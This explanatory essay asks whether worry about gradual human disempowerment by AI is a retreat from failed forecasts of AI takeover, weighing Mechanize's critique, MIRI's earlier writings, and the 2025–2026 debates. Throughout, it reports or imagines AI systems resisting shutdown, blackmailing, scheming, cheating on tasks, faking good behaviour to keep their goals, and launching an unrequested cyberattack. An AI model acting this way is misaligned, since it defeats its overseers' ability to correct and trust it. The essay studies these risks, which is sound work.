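# Is gradual disempowerment a retreat from failed predictions of AI takeover?

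## The charge and the two kinds of AI risk it compares

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any coordinated seizure of power, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces their labour and judgement. It is one of several accounts of how AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The older and better-known account is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power against human wishes, usually quickly and deliberately. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the slower account in *Gradual Disempowerment* and contrasted it with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers discussed more often.

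Some critics think the slower account is a retreat from the faster one. They say the takeover forecast was about a kind of AI that engineers did not end up building. Engineers instead built language models such as GPT and Claude, which learn to predict text and are then trained further to follow instructions. The critics hold that these models did not behave as the takeover arguments implied, and that the people who had worried about takeover then took up a new worry that the same evidence cannot count against. Proponents of the gradual account reply that their worry is older than language models and never depended on takeover forecasts.

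### The takeover argument

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sketches the classic scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). A small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent (far more capable than any human) within days, weeks or perhaps months. It needs very little computing power (the stock image is a "brain in a box in a basement") because it improves itself repeatedly. Without some technical breakthrough, its aims are badly at odds with those of its makers.

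*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning behind such scenarios in five steps. First, it is difficult to specify what people want an AI system to do. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could no longer eat. Researchers call it misalignment when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Second, systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, because a system will do better at reaching any final goal if it stays in operation, acquires resources, becomes more intelligent and keeps the goal unchanged. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this thesis instrumental convergence. Third, the system improves itself rapidly, with each round of improvement making it better at the next. Fourth, when people notice that the system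 is not doing what they wanted and try to correct it or shut it down, it resists, since it cannot reach its goal if it is switched off. Fifth, by this time the system plans, persuades and predicts so much better than humans that they cannot regain control.

Some of these steps are much easier to test on today's AI systems than others. Anyone can check whether a language model understands a loosely worded request, and researchers can set up situations in which a model might resist correction. But the last step concerns a system that surpasses humans in nearly everything at once, and no such system is available to study. A critic who thinks language models refuted the takeover argument therefore has to say which step they refuted. Defenders can't call the argument untouched without saying what its earlier steps led people to expect.

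### The gradual argument

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, illustrated the other risk in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three hundred years because they needed them. Nations that educated people and gave them political power got better armies and more productive economies. Once AI can do the work and the fighting more cheaply, citizens become a cost to the state. People who can no longer contribute economically are left with only activism to win a larger share of what AI produces. A democracy that keeps honouring their rights may be at a disadvantage against governments that do not.

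The harm in this story comes from what states and firms have reason to do once human work is worth little, and it can happen even if every AI system obeys. This makes it a structural risk, meaning one that comes from incentives, competition and institutions rather than from one faulty system or malicious user. Structural risks are easy to overlook. Swoboda and colleagues survey how AI might cause human extinction and find two main pathways in the literature, one through accidents and misuse and the other through misaligned goals. Duvenaud's state does not fit well into either.

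The word "disempowerment" can confuse this comparison because it refers to an outcome, which could come about gradually or suddenly. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, uses the word in an argument about misaligned AI, and his example of permanent disempowerment is human extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, describes a slow and voluntary handover of power and adds that humans would probably not survive it for long. How fast humans lose control and how badly they fare afterwards are separate questions. A writer who once predicted extinction and now predicts disempowerment has softened the predicted outcome, but may still expect the same sudden takeover.

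### Four claims and a two-part answer

The charge of retreat runs together four claims that can be true or false separately.

1. Arguments for AI takeover made predictions that language models did not bear out.
2. The argument for gradual disempowerment came afterwards, as a replacement.
3. The same people moved from one argument to the other without saying so.
4. The new argument escapes the evidence that hurt the old one.

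Critics tend to press one or two of these claims at a time. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are the main proponents of claim 1, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human labour, and they criticise the takeover case that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their title calls the takeover stories unfalsifiable, which conflicts with the charge that the predictions failed, because a story that nothing could falsify cannot have failed a test. A critic can make both charges by arguing that the early versions made predictions and the later versions stopped making them, but then needs to point to examples of each.

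*Varieties of Doom*, an essay by a user called jdp on LessWrong, the internet forum where much of this debate takes place, makes an argument closer to claims 3 and 4. jdp argues that "doom" covers seven different outcomes arranged in layers, from a sense that human life has lost its point, through replacement by a successor species, to a superintelligence that turns the universe into something worthless. In jdp's account, people who stop believing in one layer move their anxiety to the one before it, which is much of why discussion so rarely changes anyone's mind. The habit is recognisable, but the essay is thin evidence for it, since jdp offers a general observation about the debate and does not trace the move through anyone's dated statements.

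The proponents' answer has two parts. The first is that people described a structural loss of human control before language models existed. If so, claim 2 dates the argument too late. The rest of claim 2 could still be true, because people can return to an old argument when a newer one fails. The argument's age does not refute claim 3 either, because what Bostrom or anyone else wrote about slow loss of control years ago does not show whether a particular person who now stresses it believed it at the time.

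The other part is logical. Proponents say that the gradual argument is independent of takeover forecasts, meaning that evidence about one doesn't change the probability of the other. This addresses claim 4 by conceding its wording. If the two risks are independent, evidence against takeover doesn't weaken the gradual argument. The argument would be weaker if no evidence could count against it, but Duvenaud's version doesn't seem to have that problem, since it would be undermined by a state that kept serving its citizens long after it stopped needing their work. The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects people to understand the gradual risk much better once it starts to play out, which implies that evidence will come in. It may come late, however, and a critic can fairly complain that a forecast of slow change can't be shown wrong for many years.

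Neither part addresses claim 1. If the gradual account is independent of the takeover arguments, its proponents can concede that those arguments failed completely without weakening their own case.

### Goalpost-shifting and its look-alikes

Goalpost-shifting means replacing a claim that failed its test with another, without admitting the failure, while keeping the same conclusion. Here the conclusion is something like "AI threatens humanity's future, and companies should slow down or stop". If the first claim did not fail, the speaker had nothing to cover up, and if the speaker admits the failure, listeners can adjust their trust. Several legitimate practices can superficially resemble goalpost-shifting.

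One of them is an open change of mind. Matthew Barnett, the first-named of the Mechanize critics, is an example, though his case runs in the opposite direction to the charge. In a reply on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, he grants that his views on AI "have indeed changed over time", though by less than Kulveit had inferred. *Varieties of Doom* contains another example. Its author now doubts that the first very capable AI systems will be the alien maximisers of Yudkowsky's scenario, partly because different models trained on data about the same world seem to learn similar concepts. He thinks the most likely future is a slow decline in which cheap machine labour and autonomous weapons make people less and less worth a state's investment while birth rates keep falling. His views have therefore changed roughly as the charge describes, from a sudden catastrophe to a gradual one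 and because of language models, but he says so and gives his reasons.

A change of emphasis between risks that someone has believed in all along can also look like a retreat. Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first", and he lists it beside faster disasters that he still expects if attempts to align a superintelligence fail. If he wrote only about the gradual risk for a year, a reader who saw only that year's posts might wrongly conclude that he had abandoned his view about takeover. A change of emphasis can hide a real retreat, though, if someone nominally keeps the old view but never again defends it or estimates its probability. Telling the two apart requires finding out what the person says about takeover when asked.

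A motte-and-bailey is harder to separate from goalpost-shifting. The name comes from a type of castle whose inhabitants withdrew under attack from a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) to a cramped but defensible mound (the motte). In argument, the speaker holds a bold claim and a modest one at once, defends the modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one when the criticism stops. Someone who shifts the goalposts has given up the old claim for good.

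Vladimir Nesov, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, applies the idea to AI risk. In *Levels of Doom* he describes a person who is really worried about extinction (the bailey) but argues about existential risk (the motte), which covers disempowerment or worse. The broader claim is easier to defend because it includes many more futures. Nesov thinks people should keep the two apart, partly because some people don't think disempowerment is bad, or think it is unavoidable even in a good future. Nesov (2025), in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, makes the same accusation against optimists. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes any permanent and drastic curtailment of humanity's potential. A future in which humans keep the Solar System and AI systems take the other four billion reachable galaxies would therefore qualify, though few people would call it doom. An optimist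 can defend a low probability of doom and let listeners conclude that the probability of existential catastrophe is also low.

Nesov's position shows how a retreat from extinction to disempowerment could work, but it is poor evidence of a retreat from takeover to gradual loss, because it concerns the severity of the outcome much more than its speed. He holds that many of Yudkowsky's arguments for extinction remain convincing if one replaces extinction with disempowerment, and that objections which work only against extinction therefore tend to miss the point. A suspicious reader could cite this in support of the charge, since it is a weaker conclusion resting on largely the same arguments. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he also expects humanity to survive partly because training on human writing may leave AI systems with at least a slight regard for it, so the nature of language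 models does affect which outcome he expects. But he presents the weaker conclusion as his own forecast and says what it depends on, so readers can tell which claim he is defending.

### Persons and fields

Claim 3 is about individual authors. To establish it for one of them, a critic needs dated texts by that author from before and after language models became capable. The earlier texts must predict a takeover, and the later ones must drop that prediction without the author acknowledging the change. Claim 2 can be true even if nobody in the field changed their mind. New people can arrive with a different argument that interests editors and funders, and after a few years the typical paper on AI risk looks different.

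There is good evidence that the field's focus has shifted. Byrnes recalls that scenarios of sudden takeover were common "a decade or two ago". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, treats them as a recent addition to the conventional ones. For sudden takeover it cites Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy, Bostrom, Carlsmith, Ord, Karnofsky and Bengio, among others. For gradual disempowerment it cites Krook, Ishizaki and Sugiyama, Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit's group. None of the lead authors in the second group is named in the first, as one would expect if newcomers had introduced the argument. Lead authors are a crude measure, though, and co-authors may well have written on both. Some researchers also still defend the older argument and so have hardly replaced it with the newer one. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, published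 *The Problem* as a new introduction to AI as an extinction threat.

As Barnett and colleagues explain, the AI safety community is hard to criticize because it has no standard argument and no single text that unites it. They therefore treat Yudkowsky as its central figure. That is a sensible choice for testing claim 1, but it does not help with claim 3, because a community can appear to change its story only because a different member is speaking.

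### Origin and truth

Suppose all four claims were true of someone: he predicted a takeover, saw language models turn out otherwise, looked for a replacement and said nothing about it. Whether states will keep serving citizens whose work they no longer need would still be an open question, and his motives would not affect the answer. Judging whether an argument is true by where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Swoboda and colleagues likewise separate arguments from their origins by reconstructing popular ones without attributing them to particular people. That method suits the question of whether an argument is sound, but it cannot show whether anyone has shifted the goalposts.

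The charge therefore bears more directly on the credibility of the people who make the gradual argument than on the risk itself. Credibility still matters a good deal, because most readers cannot check a forecast about the next fifty years of economics and politics and have to decide how far to trust the forecaster. Someone who hid one failed prediction deserves less trust with the next. And if people set out to find any argument that would preserve a conclusion they already held, their finding one is weak evidence for that conclusion. Readers should then judge the argument by its premises and give no weight to its proponents' endorsement.

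## Mechanize's case that takeover arguments failed to predict language models

Barnett and colleagues wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in reply to critics who tell them their work will destroy the world. Their company aims to automate labour, so they stand to gain if people stop taking the takeover argument seriously, which is a reason to check how they choose and describe their evidence. Most of it is easy to check because it concerns the contents of a published book and what its authors wrote years earlier.

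In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that anything like today's training methods will produce AI systems whose preferences are very different from human ones. They argue that such systems, once more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. They support this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, but it would have been hard to predict from that that humans would come to enjoy ice cream. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside the network to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares think the resulting preferences are as hard to predict as the taste for ice cream.

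### The six behaviours

Barnett and colleagues do not ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They ask that a theory about training methods have some support from the systems that those methods have already produced. The book's chapter on the main argument has, by their count, about 800 words of dialogue between two imaginary aliens, more than 1,400 words on an invented company with an AI named Mink, and next to no research on real models. The nearest thing to an empirical case that they found is in the online appendix, where Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases that they think show "alien drives":

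- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, wrote worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok produced wildly antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler".
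- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Language models drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all of these things and point out that Hitler was a real person. They think the list fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. They add that the behaviours are rare and that most chatbots, like most people, are not antisemites.

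This is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but it supports their conclusion less than they suggest. Humans also seize power, and the example of Hitler makes human-like motives less reassuring. A theory of human drives that can explain blackmail and cheating can also explain a takeover. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay similarly objected that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous, so the preferences need not be alien in any strong sense. Another replied that Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for alien preferences, and that an argument without them would be a different one. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes the intermediate position that an AI with strange motives might still behave reliably enough, but that depending on this would be extremely dangerous.

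Yudkowsky and Soares also treat good and bad behaviour differently. They present the six cases as just what their theory predicts, but call language models "noisy sources of evidence" when the models are friendly. Part of this asymmetry is justified. Developers train chatbots until they sound friendly, so a chatbot would sound friendly whatever its motives. Suppose a model with good motives would call itself friendly 99 times in 100, and a model with bad motives and the same training would do so 98 times in 100. Hearing the claim would then multiply the odds of good motives by only 99/98, or about 1.01.

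Barnett and colleagues make a stronger argument from what models do than from what they say. Every day, millions of people give AI systems tasks that never appeared in the training data, often with access to new tools. Users rarely if ever catch a system plotting to kill everybody, though Barnett and colleagues think the theory would most naturally predict such plots. A defender can answer that a system too weak to take over has no reason to try. That may be right, but it also means that good behavior by today's models could hardly ever count against the theory.

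The analogy with evolution is also flawed, as Barnett and colleagues point out, because natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network, so they compare it to learning within one lifetime. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too. A commenter on the Forum objected that developers do not really use such fine control, because they choose a simple scoring rule and a standard way of updating the network, and a genome could encode rules that simple. The objection weakens the contrast, but developers also choose the training data, and the lending example depends much more on what the child hears than on fine control over the child's brain.

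### What MIRI wrote before language models

Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers could get models as fluent as today's to behave in a friendly way, and that the two have since maintained that their theory fitted all along. They think that either the two reinterpreted their old claims or the claims were always vague enough to fit anything, and that it makes no difference which. The difference does matter for claim 1, because only a reinterpreted prediction would have failed a test. The essay by Barnett and colleagues quotes nothing from before language models that would show which explanation is right.

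Barnett had reviewed the old texts two years earlier. They usually described an AI that has a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and is extremely good at bringing about high-scoring outcomes. Such an AI would sacrifice anything people care about that the rule leaves out. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a wish to get your mother away from the centre of a burning building. The wish is granted, but it didn't specify that she get out unhurt. To state the wish safely, you would have to include every judgement you would make yourself. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse gets a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

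Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, concluded from such texts that MIRI expected two problems to be hard. The first, which he called the value identification problem, was writing down a computer-usable function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. The second was getting an AI to care about maximising that function. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant. Since anyone can ask such a model whether an outcome is good or bad, Barnett thought it was on the way to supplying the function, and that MIRI should therefore consider alignment easier than it had before. He stressed that he was not claiming MIRI had thought AI would fail to understand human values.

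Yudkowsky replied in the thread under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* as if Barnett had accused him of thinking that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans approve of. He wrote that he had not thought this at any time since 1996. Complexity mattered to him because it adds difficulty to a step that is already shaky, getting the right thing into the AI's preferences. He later put a disclaimer to the same effect at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*.

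The old texts support him on this point. A 2017 MIRI research agenda, which Barnett himself quotes, warns that building a system smart enough to work out the intended goals is not enough. Humans understand that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraception anyway. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky described an AI built to produce smiles. It proposes injecting people with heroin, and its programmers forbid it. As it gets smarter, it realizes that they would also object to its next plan, so it keeps up a reassuring front to stop them from changing its goal. This AI understands what people want but doesn't care, which matches the position MIRI staff defended after GPT-4.

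So MIRI never claimed that a superintelligence would fail to understand what we want. But another participant, gallabytes, said the real dispute was over what happens before superintelligence, and that Yudkowsky had clearly expected AI to grasp human concepts only at the very end, if not later. In support, Barnett cites a 2010 exchange in which someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky answered "Well said." Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match humans in general science ability. He called this an update to some of their models of AI.

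Bensinger did not concede that the surprise made alignment much easier, and asked for concrete ways in which good language ability would help people control a superintelligence. gallabytes suggested making systems think out loud in text so people can read their reasoning. Someone else questioned the value of a function that anyone can query about what is good, arguing that a short program could do the same by phoning a random person, which nobody thinks would solve alignment. The comparison undersells the models because, as another participant pointed out, the person on the phone would be slower than the AI and lack the context for its decisions, while a language model built into the AI would share its knowledge. But the model's advice helps only if the rest of the system acts on it, and Barnett agreed that GPT-4 did not solve that part.

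It is harder to settle whether language models bear on the claim that "the AI will understand and not care." Someone on MIRI's side argued that caring should be harder to instil than understanding. Reasoning defects that give an AI false beliefs about psychology will also cause errors in astrophysics or economics, so training for general competence tends to remove them, but an AI can be indifferent to human welfare without being any worse at astrophysics. An opponent answered that developers decide what training rewards and can penalise bad conduct as heavily as bad predictions. The response was that this might still instil the wrong goals, because an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi, and believes that doing what its developers reward will help it do so, will score as well as one that shares their aims.

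If that is possible, good behaviour in training cannot show which of the two AIs the developers have. Some commenters asked, conversely, how anyone knows that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI on the history, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences. In his view, the question had always been whether *powerful* AI systems would care robustly, even under heavy optimisation. He said that language models that users cannot jailbreak (trick into ignoring their rules), even without extra filters on inputs and outputs, would change his mind.

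A year later Barnett regretted the wording of his post and restated its main idea. Around 2015, he wrote, many people on LessWrong expected developers to give an AI a specific goal, which it would follow rigidly to its logical extreme. Language models usually follow instructions as users mean them. This version of the criticism is better because it concerns how an AI acts on instructions rather than how much it understands, and it identifies a real mismatch between the old stories and the systems that companies built. Bensinger denied that the story about the broom was about poor comprehension. It was meant to show how hard it is to aim a powerful optimiser at even a small task without side effects. But people now get AI systems to do small tasks all the time, and as another commenter put it, something is wrong with a theory that implies training can't achieve this. The natural answer is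 that training will stop working once systems make plans that humans cannot supervise.

On the evidence of these texts, the takeover literature got the order of events wrong and often illustrated its argument with a kind of failure that is uncommon in language models. Its central claim, that an AI could know what people want and pursue something else, is older than the models, so it was not invented to explain them away. The accusation that its proponents always say the evidence fits is too strong. Bensinger admitted a surprise. In a published conversation, the researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky about GPT-3, and Yudkowsky allowed that it was some evidence for the outlook of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction. Under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky described two further updates. He became much more pessimistic because AI was arriving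 through deep learning at all, and nobody can see what such networks are doing inside. The central place of language models made him slightly more hopeful. A critic may find it convenient that the larger update was towards doom, but Yudkowsky did say that the evidence had changed his views.

### Evidence from weak systems about strong ones

The main reply to the Mechanize essay is that the takeover argument concerns systems far more capable than today's, so the good behaviour of present models is weak evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "after", when it could succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work on the first try after it.

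Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, gives the most detailed version of this reply. He concedes that current models are generally nice, thinks it implausible that their niceness is a front for scheming, and counts it as some evidence in favour of feeling good about those models. He argues that whatever a model learns to predict in pretraining, the stage in which it learns from human text, it also learns to produce. He roughly estimates that when a model acts skilfully, 99% of the reason is that a human would have written something similar in that situation. The model therefore picks up human habits and motives along with the skill. People who write kindly on the internet are not usually preparing to betray someone, so a model that imitates them usually isn't either.

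Later training changes the mixture. Byrnes offers a made-up example of a model facing a difficult mathematical proof. At random initialisation, its chance of writing a correct proof is about 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and training on human or AI ratings of its answers raises it to 1%. A further stage, which rewards results that a computer can verify, such as correct proofs or working code, raises it to 30%. Nearly all the improvement, measured in powers of ten, comes from imitation. But ratings can't distinguish niceness that lasts from niceness that ends when an opportunity arises, and the last stage rewards success by any means. Byrnes therefore expects the last stage to make models less trustworthy, and he cites reports from heavy users that newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat much more than their predecessors.

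Byrnes expects the really dangerous systems to be of another kind, which he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could invent science and technology from scratch, as human societies have). Such a system would get its desires from a reward function that programmers write in code, rather than learning to act by imitation, and a computer runs code exactly as written. He thinks this would bring back the old failures of AI following instructions too literally, which he says became almost a joke after ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT, researchers had collected many real examples, including a program that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

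In a stricter version of the reply, the safety of language models is a sign of their limits. People who worried about takeover were generalising from humans, who make plans, deceive one another and pursue goals across every area of life. On this view, if language models don't plot, they are not yet the kind of system the takeover argument is about. Whatever change makes them capable of original science will also make them dangerous, and developers may not notice when it happens. This version would be wrong if language models came to do original science while remaining as docile as before. It also assumes that an AI can't be brilliant without being able to plot in secret, but an AI agent might do all its serious reasoning in text that people can read.

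Barnett and colleagues do not think there is a sharp gap between before and after. They place Microsoft partway between a powerless agent and one that could take over the world, because nobody could easily shut the company down, but it could not wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle range, where people can observe problems and fix them. They say this is how language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone discovering a solution to alignment. This is compatible with the reports that Byrnes cites, because a model can get better at following instructions and also become more inclined to cheat when it can't complete a task honestly. Lessons from weak systems will carry over to strong ones at least in part if the middle range is long, but they may not if it is short or if a system within it can hide its aims.

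Mechanize calls a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence, and none about earlier systems, "functionally unfalsifiable". Anyone who waits for the decisive test will learn the result too late to use it. Several readers on the Forum objected that an argument can show a risk before there is anything to observe, since the feared behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. That is true of valid arguments with true premises, but the premises here concern how training shapes preferences, and we can check those only in today's systems.

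Defenders also say that whether a view is falsifiable depends on which rival it is compared with. The takeover argument made predictions that set it apart from the view that general AI was impossible this century. But few predictions separate it from the view that such AI will arrive and turn out fine. It is fair to blame both views for this, but outsiders still have no way to choose between them until very late.

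Some versions of the takeover argument are easier to test than others. Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour by current models as evidence for their view and its absence as noise, so it is hard to say what a current model could do that would count against them. Byrnes makes a more testable prediction that deception should increase if developers rely less on imitation and more on rewarding results. If it doesn't, that would undermine his account of why today's models are nice. The agent incidents of 2026 bear on this forecast. However, defenders should be careful about claiming such behaviour as a special success of the takeover literature, because researchers knew before MIRI existed that learning systems exploit badly chosen rewards. A commenter on the Forum recalled a 1998 paper about a simulated bicycle whose software rider earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost nothing for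 moving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

### The missing step to gradual disempowerment

Barnett and colleagues never mention gradual disempowerment. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding on to the takeover forecast whatever the evidence, which is nearly the opposite of accusing them of retreat. An accusation of retreat would not fit those two, whose 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems would overpower humanity. Byrnes also still expects ruthless AI systems that scheme against people, and he distinguishes present models from future ones to defend that old worry.

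The essay therefore lacks a step needed for the full charge, that people took up gradual disempowerment because language models had discredited takeover. That charge is best read as a reconstruction that combines essays like this one with the observation that writing on gradual loss of control has become more common. The essay provides evidence for claim 1, which the older texts support only in part. Barnett would be an odd person to add the missing step, since he sketched a gradual scenario of his own in 2023.

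## The 2026 dispute over whether takeover warnings have failed

Mechanize published its essay in November 2025. Over the next year, other critics also declared that the takeover warnings had failed, while some of those who had issued them replied that events were proving them right. Both sides got new evidence in July 2026, when a large group of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) broke into another company's computers. Claim 1, that language models did not confirm the takeover arguments' predictions, therefore needs re-examining.

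### What the sceptics say went wrong

In March 2026 the essayist Casey Mock wrote that the forecasts of "the doomer community" (people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe) had been "nearly without exception, wrong". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted him with approval in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. Mock's complaint is mostly about politics. He thinks doomers treat the political world as stable and expect people in power to respond sensibly to careful arguments, so they can't account for bad faith, impulsiveness or petty rivalry. Marcus gives the example of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who refused to let the US government use his company's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then got Sam Altman of OpenAI to sign a contract that Marcus calls weak and full of loopholes.

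If Mock is right, the doomers misjudged how governments would behave once they believed that AI was decisive. We would learn little from that mistake about whether AI systems will turn on their makers, but it would lend some support to the gradual account, which is about how states and firms behave when AI changes what they need. A takeover theorist who responded by studying governments would be filling a gap that Mock himself points out.

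Marcus also argues that people who announced that AGI was near sped up the technology they wanted to slow down, by giving the AI companies free publicity and helping convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation. That effect would not make their warnings false. His case against short timelines bears more directly on claim 1. In the summer of 2025 he listed basic things that language models got wrong, such as telling the time and following the rules of chess, and wrote that expecting solutions to all their problems within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". He also struggled to find any field in which the models truly acted without human intervention, and he thought that talk of AGI risk would become relevant only once AI could outcompete human scientists.

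Those last two remarks were soon out of date. About a year later, agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had asked for, and OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. Marcus does, however, want society to work much harder on AI safety, because he thinks even ten or twenty years would not be a long time.

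Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, from April 2026, treats fear of AI as the latest in a series. People have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilisation, which has so far survived. In the nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. Popular dread began after the First World War, when commentators everywhere feared that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation. Most named no particular weapon. The few who predicted indiscriminate bombing of cities correctly foresaw how the next war would be fought, but they greatly overestimated how far bombing would decide it.

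This record of failed predictions has a weakness as evidence against AI takeover, because nobody would be left to write about a prediction of total destruction that came true. Every generation that looks back will find only failures, however high the risk was. People also acted on some of these fears. The dread of the 1920s helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting the building of warships, and a danger can pass partly because people took it seriously. The essay concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate separately from the trend. The series also includes slow disasters, which matters more for the charge of retreat. People expected pollution and resource depletion to cause damage over decades, so slow catastrophe was a familiar forecast long before anyone could have wanted a substitute for AI takeover.

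### Pinker's letter and Alexander's reply

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, expressed scepticism about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In a later statement, in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he objected that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning, one dubious step after another. In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he thinks debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his claim that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous".

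Pinker argues that doomers have a crude idea of intelligence. They treat it as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of a news report on the letter, he also argues that doomers confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. His example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips.

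Pinker admits in the letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. He takes the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, but doesn't think agents put humanity on a path to extinction. He wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

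His older complaint about long chains of reasoning is a better argument against being certain of a takeover than against worrying about one. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the takeover argument in five steps. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is about 33% likely. At 70% per step, it is about 17% likely. In a second and much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction through AI in much the same range, between one in five and one in three.

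In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary on the exchange, Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". That fairly describes how people arrive at them, since there are no past superintelligences to base them on. But calling the scenarios preposterous also implies a very low probability, and there is no better data for that estimate.

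Whether the warnings have failed also depends on what they predicted would happen by now. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives dates. In the ending that Pinker quotes, a superintelligent AI behaves well until people believe they have solved alignment. It gives them cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, then kills them in mid-2030. Pinker remarks that the forecasters called 2027 their most likely year and that 2027 was about six weeks away, but he also notes that their median dates were somewhat later. The killing in the passage he quotes is still more than three years off, so that forecast has not failed. The scenario does illustrate the problem Barnett and colleagues raised about takeover stories, because a long period of excellent behaviour by AI would fit this ending as well as a happy one. For now, people can check only the scenario's early stages, such as how fast AI improves.

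Alexander answered the arguments in Pinker's first letter in order. To Pinker's claim that intelligence is not a single quantity, he replies that he needs only the everyday sense of the word, in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. As support, he notes that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and that researchers have found a similar general factor in rats and primates. In language models, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores, on subjects from grammar to software engineering. Alexander grants that AI is better than people at some things and worse at others, but he expects it to overtake us even in what it does worst if it keeps improving. He compares intelligence to size. A cruise ship is bigger than both a tall, thin person and a short, fat one, even though it may be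 unclear which of the two people is bigger.

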